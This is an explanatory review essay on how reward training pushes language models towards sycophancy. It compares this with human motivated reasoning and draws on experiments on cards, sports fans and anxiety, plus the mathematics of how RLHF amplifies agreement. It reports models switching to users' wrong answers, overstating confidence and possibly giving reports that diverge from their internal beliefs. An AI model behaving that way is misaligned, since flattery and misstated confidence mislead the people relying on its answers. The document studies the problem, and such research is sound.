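# How reward training distorts what AI models report believing, compared with human motivated reasoning

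## What is a belief report, and what can distort it?

A belief report is an answer, claim or stated probability that a language model outputs as its view of a fact. Developers first train the model to predict text, then reward some outputs over others so that it produces more of whatever scored well. The reward can go to true answers, but it can also go to answers that please the reader, sound confident or pass a careless check. A model trained that way may come to assert things that the evidence does not support. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for a similar problem in people, whose wishes distort some of their judgements.

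A model may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally, but give the wrong answer X when the user adds "I think the answer is X". In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with a milder version, in which the user added "but I'm really not sure". Accuracy still fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a later test by Wang and colleagues, in which users said only "I believe the answer is X" and models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families.

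Current models still do it, though very unevenly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often a model moved to the answer a user suggested, and got 21% for Claude Opus 5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. (In half of those questions the user was right and the model had been wrong, so the figures measure deference and not error.)

The model's credence, meaning the probability it gives to a claim, may have changed between the neutral answer and the second one. The model may have counted the user's opinion as evidence for X, which can be reasonable, since people who volunteer an answer are often right. Or the reasoning may have changed, since many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and there the model may have argued for X and left out the point that rules X out. Or perhaps only the report changed, and the model answered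 X even though its credence and reasoning still favoured the right answer. The user sees the same answer in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Rewarding honest reports, for instance, does not correct a credence that is already wrong.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, grades the reasoning and the answer separately, so that a clean chain of thought does not excuse an answer that drifts towards the user's error. The reasoning also affects the answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several chains of thought about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. Differences between the chains of thought typically accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities.

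Shapira and colleagues tried to separate credence from report by varying who the model was told would see its answer. In some prompts, they told it that the user would see the answer and might respond; in others, they told it that only an independent grader would. In both, they said that the score depended only on correctness. The model's answers shifted towards the user's wrong claim by about the same amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the model withholds the right answer to flatter whoever is watching. It doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreement, which could operate even when the user won't see the answer.

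### How to measure what a model believes

The easiest way to elicit a credence is to ask for a probability, but the answer is itself a belief report, so reward can distort it too. Researchers can directly check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70% to each of a hundred claims, about seventy of them should be true. To compute the usual summary, expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

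A model may be poorly calibrated either because its credences are off or because it overstates them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they put on their own answer tokens. The second gap looks like overstatement, provided token probabilities are a fair stand-in for credence.

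At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so a researcher can pose a question with fixed answer options and read off the probability of each. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure a model's "internal belief" this way, from the first token of its response. But the probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and scored the same answers after different lead-ins. The average score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers changed too, so rescaling the scores would not fix the problem.

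Another approach looks for answers that stay the same across contexts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They ask three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.

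Smolin and Wilder turn the idea into a statistical test. They gave a model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, a hidden-role game and forecasting of social science experiments. They then fitted a single hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case and checked whether it predicted outputs they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single probability stated directly had more than 90% of the hidden number's predictive power.

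Consistency tests can miss a distortion, however, if reward has shifted every answer a model gives on a topic, including its answers to neutral prompts. The answers will then agree with one another, and the distorted view will pass as the model's belief. Consistency is also a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models against the formal rules that relate probabilities to one another and found little exact coherence.

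The remaining option is to look inside. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements before anyone should call such a reading belief-like:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on facts the model ought to know;
- coherence: it respects logic and survives rephrasing;
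- uniformity: the same reading works across subjects;
- use: the model actually draws on the representation in producing its output.

A probe can learn to detect something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Early probes failed when researchers added the word "not" to the test sentences.

These measures can also contradict each other within a single conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four confidence signals while a simulated user asked again, agreed or objected. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising. The likelihood of the answer text often rose on the same turns. The probability the model gave to "my answer is true" barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer, and a probe seemed to track whether the model kept its answer, true or not. Experiments that treat just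 one of these signals as "belief" therefore call for some caution.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers would deny that language models make belief reports at all, which would leave nothing to distort. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model does not know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. An encyclopedia also contains that fact, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have, so their outputs mean nothing.

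Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Representing which sentences are true may likewise help a system predict text. Whether a system does this is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a different worry in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which is that internal representations may be unstable. If a representation does not guide behaviour steadily from prompt to prompt, it is doubtful that it counts as a belief.

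Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. No experiment on sycophancy will settle those disagreements, but the experiments require only a functional notion of belief, meaning a state that predicts what the model will answer, bet and decide, and that researchers can compare before and after reward training. Readers who dislike the word "belief" can substitute "quasi-belief", the term Chalmers (2025) uses in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* for the state he attributes to these systems.

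Researchers have to show that the functional notion of belief applies to each model separately. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number predicts the behavior of strong models well, but that of weak models much less well. This matters because researchers can most easily read activations and rerun training on small open models, where the evidence for attributing beliefs is weakest.

### Where reward pressure comes from

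Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the passage is true. Repeated over a large part of the internet, this produces fluent text and a great deal of factual knowledge, since predicting an encyclopedia well requires getting many facts right.

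Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to a prompt and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people pick A about 73% of the time. Further training pushes the original model towards answers with high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

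maximise (average reward) − (1/β) × (distance from the base model),

where the base model is the model as it stood before this reward training, and the distance measures how far the probabilities of its outputs have moved. A larger β means a harder push towards reward. Facts enter this formula only through the people who compared the answers. If they tend to prefer a confident error to a hesitant truth, the score will too.

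Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that a checker rewards wrong answers when somebody has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that systematically favours agreement may be faithfully reproducing what the raters liked. A checker that tests only the final answer also leaves much else unsupervised, including the model's stated confidence.

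Reward pressure is the push both methods create towards outputs that score higher, whatever the reason for the higher score. Factual drift is a change in a model's factual claims caused by reward pressure rather than new evidence.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

The standard account of motivated reasoning in humans is Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda defines motivation broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Both goals affect reasoning by influencing which memories, rules and strategies the person uses. Kunda counts both as motivated reasoning, but the term now usually refers to the directional kind, as it does here.

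Kunda argues that people with directional goals draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and works out why their personality suits academic life. The student doesn't notice that this search was one-sided, or that they would have recalled different memories if they had hoped for something else. But the student will still accept bad news if the evidence for it is strong enough.

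Several other things look like this from outside. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is expecting an outcome more because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, treat it as a special case of motivated reasoning. They suspect it is a weaker one, because people making a forecast know that the future will show whether they were right. They also distinguish it from over-optimism that desire didn't cause. A roulette player who falls for the gambler's fallacy, for example, will overestimate the chance of a win regardless of how much they want it. To show that desire caused the optimism, an experimenter has to vary how much people want the outcome and hold everything else constant.

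Sycophancy is endorsing a view because the user holds it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) does not count agreement as sycophancy if the model would have given the same answer without hearing the user's opinion. By this test, the model that switched to X is sycophantic. It would not be hallucinating in the ordinary sense, because it answered correctly when asked neutrally, and hallucination is confident fabrication that does not need a user's opinion to trigger it.

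Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it as true. By this definition, if the user's opinion changed the model's credence, the answer X was sincere, however poorly founded. If the opinion changed only the report, the answer was a lie only if the model also intended the user to believe it. Their benchmark builds this intent into its scenarios and does not check for it. Liang and colleagues describe a further possibility, indifference to truth, in which a model's claims have little connection to its internal belief, whereas a liar's claims run opposite to it.

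Reward is the natural candidate for the role that desire plays in people, since both can favour a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. But a person's wish is present while the person reasons, whereas reward has usually changed the model's parameters before the user types anything. Those changed parameters might steer the model's search for reasons much as a wish does. They might equally produce a collection of habits, such as agreeing when the user sounds sure, with nothing resembling a goal behind them.

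Psychologists have been through a version of this argument. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives: people drew flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed plausible given what they already believed. Shapira and colleagues, in their work on in-context updating, offer a similar deflationary reading of factual sycophancy. Their models followed false claims attributed to apparently credible outside sources far more often than claims from the user, so the fault may lie in giving assertions too much weight, with approval playing little part. (An unsupported claim did carry somewhat more weight from the user than from a neutral third party, which the deflationary reading has to explain.)

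The parallel between reward and desire is a hypothesis. If it is right, changing which answer the reward favours while keeping the evidence fixed should change what the model concludes. The change should be larger when the evidence could justify either answer than when it clearly supports one. If the change is just as large when the evidence is clear, then reward has an effect that Kunda's account of wishes does not describe.

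## When do people's wishes change their predictions?

Psychologists have run this kind of test on people since 1951 by changing which outcome would benefit a person and checking whether the person's forecast changes too. The results depend greatly on which type of forecast they ask for. In an outcome prediction, a person names one outcome, such as "the red car will win", while in a likelihood judgement, they estimate how probable an outcome is. Wishes reliably affect outcome predictions, but their effect on likelihood judgements is weaker, and psychologists have found no effect in some experiments.

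### The marked-card experiment

The standard design goes back to an experiment that Marks ran with children in 1951, which Krizan and Windschitl describe in their 2007 review. Marks used packs of cards in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% had a picture, with two packs for each percentage. The children gained a point for each picture they drew from a "winning" pack and lost a point for each one from a "losing" pack. She told them the percentage of pictures in each pack. Before every draw, she asked whether they expected a picture, and stressed that she wanted to know what they really believed would happen.

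The children gave different answers for two packs with the same proportion of picture cards, even though the evidence was the same. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one from the winning pack, and none expected to draw one from the losing pack.

Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the proportions, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points, compared with 48% when it would lose them points.

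The psychologist Rotter objected in 1954 that people in these experiments had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes. The points might have made them more likely to say that the good card was coming without changing how likely they thought it was. Later experimenters responded by telling participants to be accurate or paying them for correct predictions.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results of experiments that manipulated how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control. In 12 samples with 841 people in total, who predicted outcomes in games of chance, they found an odds ratio of 2.26. This means that if 50% of people predict a card when they don't want it, about 69% predict it when they do. They left out Marks's result, an odds ratio of 15.9, because it was an outlier and the only study of children.

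In games of chance, wanting an outcome had almost no effect, on average, on how likely people judged it to be (pooled g = 0.01, from 9 samples and 286 people). The statistic g is the difference between the average judgements for wanted and unwanted outcomes, measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

This zero is less informative than it looks, because a participant who knows that half of the cards are marked can answer "50%" whatever they hope for. Krizan and Windschitl suggest this as one reason for the contrast with outcome predictions, since participants can't work out from the proportion alone whether the drawn card will be marked.

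In experiments on more natural events, such as contests between people, participants aren't given the answer. Krizan and Windschitl found that people's wishes had a small effect on their likelihood judgements in these experiments (g = 0.20, from 5 samples and 409 people), but the individual results ranged from −0.21 to 1.30. In a darts experiment by Price, for example, people assigned to arbitrary teams gave their own side a chance 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side gave it. In a trivia contest, by contrast, people were too optimistic about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, and the two errors cancelled out.

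Krizan and Windschitl found that the effect of wishes on outcome predictions tended to be largest at even odds, with an odds ratio of 4.26 when half of the cards were marked and between 2.55 and 3.89 at the other proportions. These differences weren't statistically significant, though the test was conservative. Encouraging accuracy through instructions or money made no significant difference either, with an odds ratio of 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without. But only 5 samples had incentives and 7 did not, and they warn that it would be premature to conclude that incentives don't matter.

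### Do people believe their predictions or just guess?

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, considered four explanations for the card results. Experimenters might have hinted at the desired answer, because they knew which cards paid and asked the questions aloud. Wanting a card might make "4 of the 10 cards" seem like more than it is. People might see the evidence accurately but need less of it to predict something pleasant. Or, when they have to guess, people might guess the outcome they want. Windschitl and colleagues favoured this last explanation, which they call biased guessing.

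The researchers first ruled out hints from the experimenter. A computer told each participant what a card was worth and recorded the prediction, so the experimenter didn't know the card's value or what the participant had predicted. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct prediction. They also gained or lost a dollar if certain cards came up, whatever they had predicted. Their wishes still biased their predictions as strongly as before.

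They then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A participant might learn that they would get a dollar if the true answer was the whale, whatever they answered themselves. Their best strategy was still to give the answer they thought was right. If wishes made evidence look stronger, or lowered the amount of evidence people required, the bias should have been at least as large here, since half-remembered facts are easier to reinterpret than a stated number of cards. If people were only guessing, the bias should have shrunk, because someone who thinks there are four good cards and six bad ones can still have a feeling that a good one will come up, but someone whose knowledge suggests the lion is louder can't easily answer "whale".

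The bias shrank to a level that wasn't statistically significant. It returned when Windschitl and colleagues added questions that almost nobody could answer, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. The table gives the percentage of trials on which participants favoured a card or answer, depending on what it was worth to them.

| Task | Worth +$1 | Worth nothing | Worth −$1 |
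|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, outcome prediction | 68.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 57.9 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Near-impossible trivia questions | 48.3 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| Cards, likelihood judgement | 54.2 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

The last row comes from an experiment in which some participants marked a point on a sliding scale between the two cards instead of choosing one. Their bias was much smaller than that of participants who chose a card, and was not statistically significant. In a final experiment, participants used two sliding scales for every draw, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their "hunch or intuition". Their assessments showed no bias, but their hunches were biased towards the card they wanted.

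People can make a biased guess without misjudging the odds. With five good cards and five bad ones, either prediction has the same chance of earning the 25 cents, so predicting a good card costs nothing. With four good cards and six bad ones, predicting a good card lowers the expected bonus from 15 cents to 10. People may well give up those five cents for the pleasure of a hopeful prediction, even though they know the chance of a good card is 40%.

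The trivia evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When Windschitl and colleagues asked the same 30 people both kinds of question, the bias was 17.5 percentage points on the near-impossible questions and 8.9 on the ordinary ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

The account also implied that people should make more wishful predictions when an event is more random, because their predictions then feel more like guesses. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this with toy-car races in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty from missing knowledge. Students picked one of two covered teams of cars and earned points towards a snack whenever their team won a race. They could handle both cars before predicting the winner. Some pairs looked equally fast, and in others one car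 was visibly worn or flimsy. Each pair raced once down smooth tracks and once down a board covered in posts and rough patches, which knocked the cars about unpredictably.

When the cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time, compared with 43% for students on the blue team. When the yellow car looked faster, the figures were 85% and 83%. So the bias was much larger when the evidence was evenly matched. The obstacles made no significant difference to the bias, even though students recognised that they made the races more random. Windschitl and colleagues added more obstacles, until the slower-looking car won a third of the mismatched races, but the bias still didn't grow. Hanging a sign over the course that read "Opportunity Parkway" instead of "Hazard Parkway" didn't enlarge it either.

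They found a small effect of randomness only in a different game, in which two robots each presented a grid of coloured squares and participants had four seconds to judge which grid had more of a particular colour. The bias was somewhat larger when the computer would count only a randomly chosen section of each grid. But the bias also appeared when the computer would count every square, which left nothing to chance. Pooled over all the studies, evenly matched evidence increased the bias (d = 0.35, where d, like g, is measured in standard deviations), and randomness had no significant effect (d = 0.12).

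These results fit Kunda's view that people need some justification for the conclusion they want, since closely balanced evidence provides one. They are harder to reconcile with the original version of biased guessing, in which people feel free to be hopeful because the outcome depends on chance.

### "Who will win?" and "Who is more likely to win?"

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues offered two possible answers to both prediction and likelihood questions. Otherwise, people's likelihood judgements might have been less biased only because a sliding scale let them express doubt.

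Park and colleagues assigned each of 269 students a basketball team by coin toss. Students would get a candy bar if their team won. They then watched about six minutes of a close college game between the two teams. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Park and colleagues asked some students which team would win, and the others which team was more likely to win.

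Logically, students should give the same answer whether they are asked to predict which team will win or to say which team is more likely to win. But 75% of those asked for a prediction picked their own team, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win. The gap came from students assigned to the white team. Among them, 74% of those asked for a prediction picked white, but only 31% of those asked the other question thought white was more likely to win. Students assigned to the red team, which most people thought was in the better position, gave similar answers to both questions.

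Park and colleagues explain this by what people think the questioner wants. In a separate survey, people thought a colleague was somewhat more interested in a hunch when asking "Which team will win?" than when asking which team was more likely to win. If this explanation is right, a wishful prediction may be a poor guide to how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is. Park and colleagues also cite a study in which many petroleum experts predicted that a well would succeed when they put its chances below 30%.

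Asking about likelihood doesn't always remove the bias. Park and colleagues also showed students pictures from an obstacle race between two athletes, Hobie, who led throughout, and Cody, who followed closely. Each student was assigned one of the athletes. Students whose athlete lost would have to write about an experience of losing, while the others would rate pictures such as animal memes. Of the students assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, and 44% of those asked about likelihood said that he was more likely to win. Only 15% of the students assigned to Hobie thought Cody was more likely to win. Both groups had seen the same pictures, so wishes affected the likelihood judgements too, though less than the predictions.

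### Football fans with a season of feedback

People care more about elections, illnesses and their favourite team than about a candy bar. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore followed fans of the National Football League (NFL) through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Every week, the fans predicted the winner and the points margin of each game. Each week they could earn $3.50 minus 25 cents for every point of average error in their predicted margins, and the best forecaster won a $50 gift card. The main analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks.

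Fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time every week, and for other teams about half the time. Their favourite teams won exactly half their games. The bias was as strong at the end of the season, after four months of results, as it was after four weeks.

The fans did learn something. Their predictions about their own team came to track its wins and losses more closely, so they got better at telling promising games from unpromising ones while still expecting too much overall. (This improvement appeared only in their choice of winner. Their predicted margins were just as biased, and didn't get more accurate over the season.)

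Massey and colleagues did not assign these fans to teams at random, so something other than desire could explain the fans' optimism. The researchers controlled for the strength of the teams, the bookmakers' expectations, home advantage, and how much each fan knew about and watched each team. Being a fan still raised the chance of predicting a win by about 16 percentage points, compared with 19 without the controls. Optimism also rose in weeks when fans said they wanted the win more, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the team.

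The bias was largest in close games. When the bookmakers' odds implied an even chance, fans picked their own team to win in about 70% of cases. They named only winners and margins, never probabilities, so the 70% doesn't measure how likely they thought a win was.

In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey tested whether fans believe their optimistic predictions about their own team or make them out of loyalty. They promised fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Some fans predicted their own team's game, while others predicted a game between two teams they had no feelings about. Optimism persisted even with $50 at stake, which makes it harder to dismiss as insincere.

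But money can't settle the question completely, as Massey and colleagues had already pointed out. If the bias persists despite payment, a sceptic can say the payment was too small to overcome loyalty. If it disappears, fans may have bet against their team as insurance, so that they would at least get some cash if it lost. Massey and colleagues argue instead from the overall pattern, which loyalty could explain only if it applied to teams that fans merely liked as well as to their favourite, varied from week to week, and faded when the result was nearly certain.

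### Evidence that wishes do change probabilities

The best evidence that wishes can change people's credences, not just their predictions, comes from experiments on fear. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later, and on others a right tilt did. Participants' answers had no effect on whether they were shocked, so their best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

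Participants identified a pattern less accurately when that pattern could bring a shock. The same thing happened in the other experiments, which replaced the shock with a loss of money and, in some of them, used different visual tasks. Engelmann and colleagues report evidence against the explanations that people thought their answer could prevent the shock or that fear simply made them answer more erratically.

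In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, from 50 to 100%, under a payment scheme in which they lost money on average by misstating their confidence. The results for confidence were similar to those for accuracy. This scheme addresses Rotter's objection more directly than paying for a correct guess does. Participants also had no team to be loyal to, since they were only judging a shape on a screen.

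Engelmann and colleagues describe the bias with a simple model, in which a person chooses how far to deceive themselves by weighing comfort against its costs. The predicted amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating harm, q is the chance of harm after a threatening pattern, Z is how bad the harm is, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is the mental cost of distorting the evidence. They assume that λ is higher when the evidence is clear. The model therefore implies more wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous or the harm is worse, and less when accuracy pays more.

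Only the part about ambiguity was well supported. Larger losses made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. Multiplying the accuracy bonus by as much as 200 didn't reduce the bias in the first three experiments, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. Their extra effort apparently didn't help, because accuracy in these tasks barely depended on it.

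In the fourth experiment, effort did help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, long enough to count many of them. The larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking, specifically among people who worked harder and became more accurate. So paying people for accuracy seems to work by getting them to collect better evidence. That may be why it does so little in card experiments, where effort can't reveal the next card.

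In their fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain. They found wishful thinking about losses but a tendency towards pessimism about gains. This could help explain why earlier laboratory experiments, which mostly offered prizes, had mixed results. Among the studies Engelmann and colleagues review, Coutts found wishful thinking in one task out of three, Barron found no sign of it in how people revised their beliefs about winning money, and Mayraz found it in an experiment that failed to replicate. The near-zero result for likelihood judgements in 2007 also came mostly from experiments with prizes, so it does not show that wishes never affect those judgements.

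### How a Bayesian could look biased

People sometimes appear to be thinking wishfully when they are revising probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, as a Bayesian would. The main dispute is over experiments in which people estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn the average risk and then estimate again. Sharot and others reported that people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news, as if they were discounting what they didn't want to hear. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics, including Shah and Burton, have argued that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce this result.

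People can revise their risk estimates more after good news than after bad news even when they reason correctly. Suppose a woman has no family history of a disease, and this halves her odds of getting it compared with the average person. If she thinks the average risk is 20%, she should put her own at about 11%. On learning that the average is really 40%, she should raise her estimate to 25%, an increase of 14 percentage points. If she had instead thought the average was 60%, she should have started at about 43% and lowered her estimate to the same 25%, a decrease of 18 points. Her error about the average was 20 points in both cases, and she did the arithmetic correctly, but she revised more after the good news. A researcher who expected equal revisions would wrongly conclude that she was ignoring bad news.

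Uneven knowledge can also make a whole group's predictions look like wishful thinking. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* reports on a study in which NFL fans collectively expected their teams to win more than 300 games. With 32 teams playing 16 games each, a season has only 256 games to win, so the fans must have been too optimistic overall. But this may be because they knew more about their own team's strengths than about its opponents'.

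Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss puts a student on the white team, that is no evidence about whether the white team will win, so two groups of Bayesians who watched the same video should arrive at the same probability. A Bayesian could still predict a win for their own team, for fun or out of team spirit, without holding a false belief. The confidence reports in the shock experiment are much harder to explain this way. The experimenters decided which tilt was dangerous, so the danger was no evidence about which tilt had appeared, and participants had a financial reason to report their confidence accurately.

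## Why does training on human approval make models agree with users?

When people compare two answers, they sometimes prefer the one that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices gives such answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model produce them more often. In the card and basketball experiments, people leaned towards outcomes that would benefit them. In RLHF, the raters have the preference, and it affects the model only through the scores.

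This explanation is broadly correct but incomplete. The raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak on average, and many models defer to users before anyone has rated their answers.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features are equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful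 answers.

Another experiment used 266 misconceptions to compare replies that convincingly agreed with the user with replies that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

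The crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, and Sharma and colleagues didn't let them look anything up. So some of what looks like a taste for agreement is probably just difficulty telling which answer is true. (The agreeing replies were also the best of 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary sycophantic reply would probably have lost more often.)

A larger analysis by Meta researchers found that raters were less to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers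 from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in Community Alignment.

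But raters who reward agreement only when the user is right could still produce a sycophantic model. If most users in the data are right, raters will usually prefer answers that agree. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may then learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since they trained no models on the raters' choices.

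### How optimisation amplifies the preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out what happens when training pushes a model towards a reward that favours agreement. Their starting point is the RLHF goal of earning a high reward without moving too far from the base model. If training reaches this goal perfectly, the new probability of each answer y is

P_new(y) = P_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the push and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the base model already gives. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 1, their relative odds change by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

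Suppose the user has stated a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The formula above then implies that

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. So training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is over-represented among the answers with large weights, and reduces it when correction is.

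The size of the change also depends on how often the base model agreed to begin with. Call this rate p. For answers that either agree or correct, the theorem becomes

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects.

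For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1. This adds 1 to the log-odds of agreement, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A model that agreed half the time (odds of 1 to 1) now agrees 73% of the time (2.72 to 1), and a model that agreed 5% of the time (1 to 19) now agrees 12.5% of the time (2.72 to 19). The table also includes a model that almost always corrects the user, and shows the effect of adding 4 to the log-odds instead of 1.

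| Base agreement rate | After adding 1 to the log-odds | After adding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |

A modest reward for agreement barely changes a model that is already sure of its answer, because the model gives so few agreeing answers to reinforce. The last column shows the limits of this protection. The base rate is measured after the user has stated the false belief, so a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but wavers after reading the user's opinion does not count as sure.

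When β is small, the change is roughly βp(1 − p) times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones, so a positive gap means more sycophancy. When β is large, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5. For a model that starts at 50% agreement, agreement rises to 51% when β is 0.2 but falls to about 15% when β is 1, because the rare corrections that score 5 then outweigh the agreeing answers.

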